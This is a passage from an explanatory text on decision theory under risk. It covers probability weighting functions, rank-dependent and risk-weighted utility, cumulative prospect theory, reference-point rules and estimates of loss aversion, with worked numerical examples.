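| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.630 |

The weight on the top prize is almost twice its probability, and the weight on the middle prize is less than two-thirds of its probability. With utility equal to dollars, the gamble is worth 27.8 dollars, compared with an average payoff of 25 dollars. If we cut the top prize to 20 dollars, it becomes the second-largest prize, and the weight on its 10 per cent chance falls from 0.186 to 0.052.

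We can also work out the same value in steps. The person gets 0 for sure, has a 40 per cent chance of gaining at least 50, and has a 10 per cent chance of gaining another 50. The value is $50\,w(0.4) + 50\,w(0.1)$, which is again 27.8. In this form it is easy to see that the formula respects dominance, because a dominating gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching every level. The gamble on 100 or 45 dollars is now worth 22.0, below the 26.1 for a 20 per cent chance of 100.

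### The inverse-S shape

Tversky and Kahneman estimated $w$ from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with series of sure amounts. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, a 50 per cent chance at 36 and a 95 per cent chance at 78. To describe such answers they used

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

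where $\gamma = 1$ gives the straight line of expected utility. For gains, the median estimate was 0.61, which is the value behind all the weights above. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another formula from axioms about choice:

$$w(p) = \exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right), \quad 0<\alpha<1$$

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman, $\gamma = 0.61$ | Prelec, $\alpha = 0.65$ |
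|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.455 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.793 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

Both curves lie above the straight line for small probabilities and below it for large ones, and both are steep at the ends and flat in the middle, a shape economists call an inverse S. According to Prelec, estimated curves cross the line at a probability of about one-third. His own formula always crosses at $1/e$, or about 0.37. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by saying that people notice a change in probability less the further it is from impossibility or certainty. With their function, raising the probability of a prize from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.186 to its weight, raising it from 30 to 40 per cent adds 0.052, and raising it from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.288.

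When a probability weighting function is fitted together with a utility function, a wrong assumption about utility could distort its shape. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* avoids this by using "ladders", series of questions that differ only in a shared outcome, so the test works for any utility function. The answers implied a weighting function that is concave below a probability of about 0.40 and convex above it.

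Prelec's formula also has a testable signature. Suppose someone is indifferent between a simple gamble with a chance $r$ of a prize and a two-stage gamble, in which a chance $q$ leads to a further chance $p$ of the same prize. If the person applies $w$ at each stage, then $w(p)\,w(q) = w(r)$, and with Prelec's formula this becomes

$$(-\ln p)^{\alpha} + (-\ln q)^{\alpha} = (-\ln r)^{\alpha}$$

Squaring all three probabilities doubles each logarithm, which multiplies every term by $2^{\alpha}$, so the person should still be indifferent. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016) tested this condition in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, and their data supported it. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to experimental data. The best combination used a power value function, Prelec's weights and a logit choice rule.

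Tversky and Kahneman considered their weighting formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may greatly overweight tiny chances or ignore them. At one in a million, the formula gives a weight of 0.000219, which is 219 times the probability. Even with the slightly curved utility they estimated ($x^{0.88}$), a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars would be worth 69 dollars. Real lotteries could not sell tickets at anything like that price, so the formula is a poor guide to the gambles that people most often use to illustrate it.

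### Lottery tickets, insurance and the Allais choices

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although both cost more than they pay back on average. This is hard to explain with expected utility, because buying insurance requires a concave utility function and buying a lottery ticket requires a convex one. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage drew attention to the problem in 1948. An inverse-S weighting function explains both purchases even if utility is linear. A 1 per cent chance of winning 200 dollars is worth $0.055 \times 200$, or about 11 dollars, instead of its expected value of 2 dollars. A 1 per cent chance of losing 200 dollars has a weight of $1 - w(0.99) = 0.088$ because the loss is the worst outcome, so the person would pay up to 17.70 dollars to avoid the risk.

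The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued the ticket at 10 dollars, close to the prediction, but the risk of loss at only 3 dollars. That is more than the average loss of 2 dollars, so the prediction has the right direction, but its size is far off. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave losses separate weights, as cumulative prospect theory does.

The same function reproduces the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem. With linear utility, the person prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, because $0.607 \times 4000$ is 2,430. When both chances are a quarter as large, the 4,000 prize has a weight of 0.261 and the 3,000 prize 0.291, so the gambles are worth 1,043 and 872 and the person switches to the larger prize. Lowering the chance from certainty to 80 per cent reduces the weight by 39 per cent, while lowering it from 25 to 20 per cent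 reduces the weight by only 10 per cent. Under CRRA utility, the switch occurs for any $r$ between about −0.73 and 0.62.

In Allais's common consequence problem, choosing the gamble means giving up the last percentage point of certainty, which has a weight of 0.088. In the second choice, lowering the chance of winning from 11 to 10 per cent reduces the weight by 0.009. The function therefore fits the Allais choices at the classic numbers, but not the reverse effects that we saw at low winning chances.

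### Two reasons to avoid a risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but dislikes giving up a guaranteed cup for a chance of more. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with the same concave utility function. In rank-dependent utility, the first person has a concave utility function $u$, and the second has a linear $u$ and a pessimistic weighting function $w$. Diecidue and Wakker define pessimism as giving an outcome of a given probability more weight the worse it ranks, and show that this is equivalent to a convex $w$. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker values this separation because it allows utility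 to have a meaning outside gambling, such as in judgements about welfare.

Suppose somebody has linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights, and states certainty equivalents for gambles on 16 or 64 dollars. An analyst who fits expected utility to those certainty equivalents will wrongly infer that the person's utility is curved.

| Chance of 64 dollars | Average payoff | Stated value | $r$ that expected utility infers |
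|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20.80 | $24.94 | −0.93 |
| 50% | $40.00 | $36.19 | 0.48 |
| 90% | $59.20 | $50.16 | 1.88 |

The true $r$ is 0 throughout the table. At even odds, this person looks almost exactly like the earlier person with $r = 0.5$. If the person with $r = 0.5$ also had these weights, they would value the even-odds gamble at 32.29 dollars, and an analyst who assumed expected utility would infer an $r$ of 0.96. De Palma and colleagues conclude that researchers who assumed expected utility have generally overestimated how concave utility is. If the estimate of $r$ rises with the chance of the better payoff, as it does here, the analyst is probably attributing the effect of decision weights to the curvature of the utility function.

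Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down even chances of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down even chances of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum. Someone with linear utility who puts a weight of 0.42 on the better outcome of a coin toss also refuses the small bet, but accepts the larger one if the prize exceeds about 1,380 dollars.

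### Weights that follow the payoffs

In rank-dependent utility, only the order of the payoffs affects the weights. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, let the weights depend on how sharply the payoffs of the two options differ. They list every combination of payoffs that can occur and score each combination, for example by

$$\sigma(x,y) = \frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|+\theta}$$

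where $\theta$ is a positive number. They then rank the combinations by score, multiply the probability of the one ranked $k$ by $\delta^{k}$, with $\delta$ at most 1, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1. At $\delta = 1$ nothing is distorted, and a smaller $\delta$ means that the person attends more to the largest contrasts.

Their main example is a version of the common consequence problem. People choose between a sure 2,400 dollars and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The contrast between nothing and 2,400 stands out most. If value is linear in money, this contrast counts $0.01 \times 2400\,\delta$ against the gamble and the extra 100 dollars counts $0.33 \times 100\,\delta^2$ in its favour, so the person takes the sure money if $\delta$ is below 0.73. In the second choice, a 33 per cent chance of 2,500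 faces an independent 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The contrast between 2,500 and nothing stands out most, and the person picks the gamble on 2,500 at any $\delta$.

If a single draw decides both options in the second choice, the 1 per cent chance of missing out on 2,400 stands out again, and salience theory predicts that people won't switch. Bordalo and colleagues tested this and other predictions in experiments and found strong support. An older result conflicts with the theory. Tversky and Kahneman had 156 money managers choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid a sure 25,000 dollars. The other paid 75,000 after a rise of more than 35 points, nothing after a rise of 30 to 35 points, and 25,000 otherwise. Sixty-eight per cent took the sure sum. When both options paid nothing for changes below 30 points, 77 per cent chose the chance of 75,000, and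 53 per cent made both choices. Because the same events decided both options, the contrasts that matter are identical in the two problems, and salience theory predicts no switch. Contrast may well draw attention, but it can't fully explain the Allais choices.

### Can it be rational to weight outcomes by rank?

Most economists who use decision weights want to describe behaviour and still regard expected utility as the standard of good choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes this standard in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lists the outcomes from worst to best and adds up the steps between them:

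$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\left[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\right]$$

This is rank-dependent utility with a risk function $r$ in place of $w$, and the probabilities can be the person's own degrees of belief. Here $r$ is a function, not the CRRA parameter. A convex $r$ describes a person who avoids risk. With $r(p) = p^2$, a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 units of utility and a 50% chance of 0 is worth 25 units.

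In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak claims that preferences depend on three attitudes: how much a person values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much they care about what happens in worse cases compared with better ones. Expected utility does not allow for the third. Two people can agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether a chance of something excellent makes up for a lower guaranteed minimum. Buchak considers neither view irrational.

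Defenders of expected utility often reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million includes regret, so it is worse than merely getting nothing. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed a general method for redescribing outcomes so that Buchak's maximisers count as maximising expected utility. Suppose a gamble offers utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with chances of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. With $r(p) = p^2$ its value is 4.14. Pettigrew's method gives the same value as an ordinary expectation by changing the utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Buchak objects that such numbers no longer measure anything we would recognise as liking an outcome, which seems right to me.

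The hardest objections concern sequences of choices. Suppose a person whom Buchak calls Rhoda has $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 2 for 5 million. Allais's first choice is between a sure million and a gamble settled by a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Tickets 1 to 89 pay 1 million, tickets 90 to 99 pay 5 million, and ticket 100 pays nothing. Rhoda values the sure million at 1 and the gamble at $0.99^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.990$, so she takes the million.

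- After Rhoda has chosen the million, somebody tells her whether the ticket is 90 or above. If it is, the gamble is now worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2 = 1.65$, so she pays a fee to switch. Had she taken the gamble at the start, she would have had the same payoffs without the fee.
- If Rhoda foresees this, she knows that learning about the ticket will lead her to the gamble, worth 0.990. She will therefore pay almost 0.01 not to be told. But refusing to pay and then keeping the million would leave her better off on every ticket.

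Briggs (2015), reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, sets out Buchak's reply that the two traps depend on incompatible assumptions about how people plan. The first works only on a naive chooser, who takes whichever step looks best at the moment, and Buchak agrees that this is a bad way to choose. The second works only on a sophisticated chooser, who predicts their own later choices and plans around them. Buchak argues that the better sequence was never available to this chooser, since Rhoda knows that she would not keep the million once she had been told. Neither trap works on a resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and sticks to it.

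Briggs is not persuaded that sophisticated choice adequately defends Rhoda, and Buchak admits that the theory has drawbacks. Resolute choice is the safer defence, but it requires Rhoda to refuse a trade she prefers at the time only because she had planned to. An expected-utility maximiser never faces that conflict between plan and preference. De Palma and colleagues, who are concerned with applied modelling, note that there seems to be no consistent method for using such theories in decisions that unfold over time, and they consider this a strong argument for expected utility as a standard.

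Resolute choice leads to a further difficulty, which *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* develops from a story by the economist Paul Samuelson. A colleague refused an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Buchak's rule seems to explain this. With straight-line utility and $r(p) = p^2$, one bet is worth −25 dollars, three or more together are worth taking, and a hundred are worth over 4,000. But people face a long series of small risks, and a resolute person who treats them all as one large gamble should accept nearly every favourable bet, much as an expected-utility maximiser with straight-line utility would. The theory then fails to justify the everyday caution that motivated it. It can justify that caution if people may consider each bet alone, but its advice then depends on how they divide up their choices.

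This argument is weaker for rare choices with enormous stakes, such as Allais's. For these choices, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise a different problem in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only when the description of each outcome includes everything the person cares about. Described that way, a sure million is itself a gamble, because a life with a million dollars can still go well or badly. Without a certain option, the theory has trouble producing the usual Allais choices. Buchak has offered two replies, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both.

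## What does a reference point add, and where does it come from?

Decision weights change how much each probability counts, but they don't determine what payoffs are measured from. The textbook model measures outcomes as final wealth, so winning 500 dollars means owning 500 dollars more. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky tested this assumption with two problems. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned, and then to choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 pounds, and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000.

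In terms of final wealth, both groups had the same choice between 1,500 pounds for sure and equal chances of 1,000 and 2,000. But 84 per cent of the first group took the sure amount, and 69 per cent of the second group gambled.

A logit model on final wealth must predict the same share for the sure 1,500 in both groups, whatever its utility function and precision. Random preferences, rank-dependent utility and the more flexible error terms lead to the same prediction, because they also depend only on final payoffs and probabilities, which are identical here. But the sure option's share was 84 per cent in one group and 31 per cent in the other, a far larger difference than chance could produce in groups of this size.

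Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people ignored the bonus, since they would get it whichever option they chose, and looked only at the gains or losses that came after it. The level from which a person counts gains and losses is called the reference point.

### Valuing gains and losses separately

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, combines a reference point with rank-dependent weights. It starts with a value function for gains and losses:

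$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Their median estimates were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each dollar matters less the further it lies from the reference point, a property they call diminishing sensitivity. The first 100 dollars of a gain add 57.5 to its value, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 38.2. The same flattening for losses makes people willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

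The theory then applies rank-dependent weighting twice. It ranks gains from the best down and losses from the worst up, with a weighting function for each:

$$\pi^+(x) = w^+\big(P(x \text{ or better})\big) - w^+\big(P(\text{better than } x)\big)$$

$$\pi^-(x) = w^-\big(P(x \text{ or worse})\big) - w^-\big(P(\text{worse than } x)\big)$$

The value of a gamble is the sum of $\pi^+(x)\,v(x)$ over its gains and $\pi^-(x)\,v(x)$ over its losses. Tversky and Kahneman used the same formula for both weighting functions, with a parameter of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 50% chance therefore has a weight of 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss.

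With these numbers, the sure gain of 500 pounds is worth 237 and the even chance of gaining 1,000 is worth 184, so the person takes the sure gain. The sure loss of 500 is worth −534 and the even chance of losing 1,000 is worth −446, so the person gambles. Loss aversion doesn't cause this switch, because both options in the second problem contain only losses, and multiplying both values by $\lambda$ doesn't change which is larger.

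The reference point matters in mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate their formula with a die roll. If the die shows an even number, you win that many dollars, and if it shows an odd number, you pay that many. On average, you gain 50 cents per roll.

| Outcome | Decision weight | Value of the outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| win 6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
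| win 4 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| win 2 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| lose 1 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| lose 3 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| lose 5 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The contributions add up to −1.44, so a person with these parameters would pay about 60 cents to avoid the game. The six weights add up to 0.87. They don't have to add up to 1, because in a mixed gamble the weights for gains and losses come from different functions.

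Ordinary rank-dependent utility has only one weighting function, so the weights it gives to gains determine the weights it gives to losses. If the better half of a coin toss has a weight of 0.42, the worse half must have 0.58. Tversky and Kahneman's data contradict this, because all 25 of their students gave an even chance a weight below one half for both gains and losses. Separate weighting functions for gains and losses also lower the predicted price for avoiding a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 dollars from 17.70 dollars to 5.11, much closer to the median student's price of 3 dollars.

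The theory's best-known prediction is a fourfold pattern, in which attitudes to risk depend on both the size of the probability and whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.

| Gamble | Average payoff | Median valuation | Choices that fit the pattern, all gambles of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | 78% risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | 88% risk-averse |
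| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | 80% risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | 87% risk-seeking |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four attitudes. Students who were more cautious about likely gains also tended to be slightly bolder about likely losses, so a single risk-aversion parameter for each person would describe their choices badly.

### Turning down 110 dollars against 100

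Consider an even bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100. Many people refuse it. Under cumulative prospect theory its value is

$$0.421 \times 110^{0.88} - 0.454 \times 2.25 \times 100^{0.88} = 26.3 - 58.8 = -32.5$$

so the person refuses, and does so at any level of wealth, because wealth doesn't enter the calculation. A loss-aversion parameter of only 1.01 would be enough, given the other 1992 estimates. With $\lambda = 2.25$, the win would have to reach 274 dollars before the person accepted. The median student in the 1992 experiment asked for 202, so the fitted formula exaggerates the reluctance somewhat.

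Expected utility over final wealth can explain the refusal only through the curvature of the utility function, and Rabin's argument of 2000 is that this much curvature has absurd consequences. We met the conclusion in connection with decision weights. The reasoning needs only the fact that, for a risk-averse person, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Let $u'(W)$ be the utility of one more dollar at wealth $W$. Each of the 110 dollars in the win adds at least $u'(W+110)$, and each of the 100 dollars in the loss takes away at most $u'(W-100)$. A person who refuses the bet must therefore satisfy

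$$110\,u'(W+110) < 100\,u'(W-100)$$

So a dollar is worth less than 10/11 as much to this person once they are 210 dollars richer. If they refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the same factor applies to each further 210 dollars. Once they are 21,000 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 0.01 per cent of what it is worth now.

These shrinking amounts have a finite sum, so even an infinite gain is worth no more than 2,310 dollars would be if each were worth what a dollar is worth to the person now. As the person loses money, a dollar becomes at least 1.1 times as valuable for every 210 dollars lost, so losing 1,680 dollars is as bad as losing more than 2,400 dollars at the present value to the person of a dollar. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or winning any sum, however large. With a sharper calculation, Rabin gets the same result for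 a loss of 1,000 dollars.

Rabin's argument works even if we know how people would choose only over a limited range of wealth. It implies that someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

Loss aversion has no such consequences, because it puts a kink at the reference point instead of spreading the curvature over all of a person's wealth. With the 1992 parameters, a person accepts a 50-50 bet that could lose $1,000 if the possible gain exceeds about $2,740.

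Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argued that the problem arises when utility depends on wealth and disappears when it depends on income. This seems right, but income here means money measured from the person's current position, so Cox and Sadiraj are using a reference point without calling it one.

Decision weights alone can also explain why someone refuses the small bet and accepts a large one, but Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's apply to such theories too. Weights are a fragile explanation because they can stop predicting refusal when the person already faces other risks. Suppose a person with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weights has a yearly income that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation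 of 10,000 dollars. The coin toss raises the average of that curve by 5 dollars and its standard deviation by 55 cents, so the person should accept. Loss aversion fails in the same way if the person adds the toss to their other risks before judging it. To explain the refusal, we have to assume that people judge the bet by itself and measure gains and losses from their present position.

### Which level counts as zero?

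Prospect theory has no rule for finding the reference point. Harry Markowitz, who had proposed a similar idea called customary wealth in 1952, wrote that "it would be convenient if I had a formula" for it. Analysts usually assume the reference point is the status quo, but a person might also measure gains and losses from a hoped-for outcome, a norm or a neighbour's salary. An analyst who can pick the reference point after seeing the choices can explain almost any of them.

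The most influential attempt at a formula comes from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in papers of 2006 and 2007. People, on their account, compare what they get with what they expected to get. Someone who expected a bonus of 1,000 dollars and receives 600 has lost 400, although they are richer than before. If a person has been expecting to play a gamble, the reference point is the gamble itself, and they compare each outcome with every outcome that might have happened:

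$$KR = \sum_i p_i\,x_i + \sum_i \sum_j p_i\,p_j\; g(x_i - x_j)$$

Here $g$ leaves a gain unchanged and multiplies a loss by $\lambda$. The formula must include the average payoff because a sure amount equals its own expectation, so it produces no gain or loss. Without that term, a sure dollar and a sure thousand dollars would both be worth zero.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, list six rules for setting the reference point that use only the payoffs and probabilities on offer. One of them, which they call MaxMin, sets it at the largest payoff the person can be sure of getting. The rule generalises John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker's earlier finding that people comparing a gamble with a sure amount often take the sure amount as given and see the gamble as a chance to gain or lose relative to it. Reasoning this way was also most common in a later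 study, in which participants thought aloud while choosing between a fixed length of life and a gamble on a longer or shorter one.

The two gambles that Baillon and colleagues use to explain MaxMin also show how much the rule matters. Gamble A pays 100 or nothing with equal chances, and gamble B pays 75 with a 25 per cent chance and otherwise 25. In the comparison here, probabilities are unweighted, value is linear in money except that losses are multiplied by $\lambda = 2.25$, and only the reference point changes.

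| Rule | Reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | A |
| Largest safe payoff (MaxMin) | 25 | 9.4 | 12.5 | B |
| Smaller of the two top prizes (MinMax) | 75 | −71.9 | −84.4 | A |
| Most likely payoff | 25 | 9.4 | 12.5 | B |
| Each gamble's average payoff | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 18.8 | 25.8 | B |
| Each gamble itself | A for A, B for B | 18.8 | 25.8 | B |

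The values in the last two rows include the average payoff, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. The same person, with the same loss aversion, chooses A under two of the rules and B under the other four.

A reference point can also explain choices that we have so far attributed to decision weights. In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, somebody who uses MaxMin takes the sure 3,000 as the reference point. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 becomes an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 3,000. With losses weighted 2.25 times as heavily as gains, this is worth $800 - 1{,}350 = -550$, so they refuse it. In the scaled choice both options can pay zero, so the reference point is zero. A 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth 800 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth 750, so the person switches to the chance of 4,000 without any weighting of probabilities.

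MaxMin does not explain the framing problems, however. It makes the sure option the reference point, so the gamble in both versions is an even chance of gaining or losing 500, and MaxMin predicts the same choice in each. The other rules in the table do too, except for the status quo, which predicts different choices only if people treat the imaginary bonus as already theirs. I don't see how any one of these six rules could account for both results with unweighted probabilities.

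### Seventy choices in Moldova

Baillon and colleagues studied which rules people use to set their reference points. Their 139 participants, mostly students at the Technical University of Moldova, each made 70 choices between two gambles with up to four payoffs. The researchers selected the gambles so that the rules would imply very different reference points. One participant in three played out one of their choices for real and won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage.

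They used the same model with every reference-point rule, so that differences in fit could come only from the rules. The value of a gamble was its average payoff plus its prospect-theory value relative to the reference point, and a logit formula turned differences in value into choice probabilities. They then estimated how likely a randomly chosen person was to follow each rule.

| Rule | Estimated share of people |
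|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% |
| Largest safe payoff (MaxMin) | 30% |
| Each gamble itself | 20% |
| Smaller of the two top prizes (MinMax) | 10% |
| Each gamble's average payoff | 6% |
| Most likely payoff | 1% |

The fitted rules predicted about 70 per cent of the choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation. Participants who faced the same question twice gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time, so a better rule could have explained little more. The status quo and MaxMin kept the largest shares in the alternative versions of the model. The share for the gamble itself was less robust. It fell to 10 per cent when the researchers removed probability weighting from that rule, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's original theory.

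Expectations did badly for another reason. Suppose somebody with $\lambda = 2.25$ is offered a free 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's formula the ticket is worth 10 for its average payoff, plus 9 for the gain of winning when the person might have lost, minus 20.25 for the loss of not winning when the person might have won. The total is −1.25, so the person turns down the free ticket. Whenever $\lambda$ is above 2, this happens for some small chance of winning. In the experiment, two of the questions included a dominated gamble, and 31 people chose it at least once. They were more likely than the rest to use the gamble itself as their reference point (30 per cent against 18 per cent).

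The study is weaker evidence against expectations as reference points in general. Kőszegi and Rabin intended this version of their theory for choices made long before the outcome arrives, such as buying insurance. In their other version, the reference point is the person's preferred option from the menu. Baillon and colleagues couldn't estimate that version because the reference point then depends on the value it is supposed to determine. Nobody in the experiment could leave with less money than they brought, so people whose reference point was the status quo never faced a loss. No probability was below 5 per cent, and a safe minimum may matter less when the chance of falling below it is one in a thousand.

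The usual assumption that the reference point is the status quo is wrong for most people in this sample. For experiments with mixed gambles, Baillon and colleagues suggest including in every choice a gamble whose worst payoff is zero. MaxMin then gives the same reference point as the status quo, zero, provided the other option can end in a loss.

### How much more do losses weigh?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of $\lambda$ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10, and most features of the studies made little difference to it. A post on the blog Healthcare Economist, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), reports lower estimates from two smaller reviews. The estimate was 1.31 from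 17 studies of gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices.

People vary widely around the average. In the Moldovan data, the median person had a $\lambda$ of 1.59, and the middle half of the sample ran from 1.19 to 2.25. The people who used MinMax had a median of 0.50, so they weighed gains twice as heavily as losses. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of the students in their laboratory samples also gave gains more weight than losses, and that this was substantially more common outside those samples. A figure of about 2 may therefore describe students better than it describes the public.

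Part of the disagreement over $\lambda$ comes from the formula used to calculate it. In 1992, the median student said that a win of 202 dollars would make up for an even chance of losing 100. Four reasonable sets of assumptions give four different estimates of $\lambda$ from this answer.

| Assumptions | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Value linear in money, no weighting | 2.02 |
| Value curved ($\alpha = 0.88$), no weighting | 1.86 |
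| Value curved, 1992 weights for gains and losses | 1.72 |
| Value linear, rank-dependent weights of 0.42 and 0.58 | 1.47 |

When studies make different assumptions, their estimates of $\lambda$ differ partly because their formulas do. Tversky and Kahneman had better evidence for a kink than any single estimate of $\lambda$. They asked what prize would make an even chance of winning it or losing 50 dollars as good as an even chance of winning 50 or losing 20. The median answer was 112, so an extra 30 dollars of loss required an extra 62 dollars of gain. Then they added 70 dollars to every fixed amount, which turned all the losses into gains. Now getting 30 dollars less in the worse outcome required only 29 dollars more in the better one. Being 70 dollars richer can hardly change anyone's utility of wealth enough to explain the difference, and rank-dependent utility without a reference point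 can't explain it either.

### Defining loss aversion when probabilities have weights

Economists have several definitions of loss aversion, and two papers from 2026 compare them. The oldest definition, from the 1979 paper, is that a person dislikes every even bet to win or lose the same amount. William Neilson proposed a stricter one, which Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, analyse in detail. With the reference point at zero, weak loss aversion requires that

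$$\frac{v(z)}{z} \le \frac{v(y)}{y} \quad \text{for every loss } y \text{ and every gain } z$$

Under weak loss aversion, the average value of a dollar gained never exceeds the average value of a dollar lost, however different the two amounts are. Equivalently, the person never strictly prefers a fair two-outcome bet to not betting, even when the bet combines a large, unlikely loss with a small, likely gain. Strong loss aversion, which implies the weak version, requires that the slope of the value function at any gain never exceed its slope at any loss. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that, for a value function with a kink and the usual S shape, weak loss aversion implies strong loss aversion only if the curve for losses doesn't flatten out too much.

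This puts loss aversion in conflict with diminishing sensitivity. Even Tversky and Kahneman's own value function fails Neilson's test. Suppose a fair bet has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing 1,000 dollars and otherwise gains 1 dollar. The loss has a value of only −982 because the curve flattens for large losses, while the gain has a value of 1 and is a thousand times more likely. Without decision weights, the person accepts the bet.

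Their weights reverse this choice by raising the influence of the one-in-1,001 chance more than eightfold, so the person firmly refuses the bet. Neilson's definitions depend only on the shape of the value function, which is a poor guide to which bets a person will refuse once decision weights are included.

Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, propose measuring risk sensitivity with acceptance thresholds instead. An acceptance threshold is the chance of winning at which a person is just willing to take a bet with a given win and loss. They show that their measure agrees with the older definitions in many cases but can differ from them when the odds are uneven or the probabilities are weighted.

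The 1992 parameters show why this is useful. With a $\lambda$ of 2.25 and no decision weights, a person needs a 69 per cent chance of winning to accept a bet to win or lose the same amount. With the weights, they need 79 per cent. If we keep the weights but remove loss aversion by setting $\lambda$ to 1, they still need about 53 per cent, so they refuse a fair toss even though their value function treats gains and losses alike. An experimenter can observe this threshold directly, whereas $\lambda$ depends on the rest of the formula. But we cannot use a threshold alone to separate a dislike of losses from a distorted view of the odds, and neither paper has data on how people's thresholds vary with the size of the bet.

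## How are decision-weighted models fitted to choices, and which logit problems remain?

Researchers infer decision weights and loss-aversion parameters from choices, which requires an error term. They usually value each gamble by rank-dependent utility or cumulative prospect theory, then put the difference between the two gambles' values into the logit formula in place of the difference in expected utility.

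### One choice by hand, then many

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters can be used to value a choice between a sure 30 dollars and a gamble with equal chances of 16 or 64 dollars. The gamble's payoffs have values of $64^{0.88} = 38.85$ and $16^{0.88} = 11.47$. The better payoff has a decision weight of 0.421 and the worse one 0.579, so the gamble is worth $0.421 \times 38.85 + 0.579 \times 11.47 = 22.99$. The sure 30 dollars is worth 19.95. Multiplying the difference of 3.04 by a precision of 0.2 gives 0.61, and the logit formula then gives a 65 per cent chance of choosing the gamble.

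The table adds two more choices for the same person.

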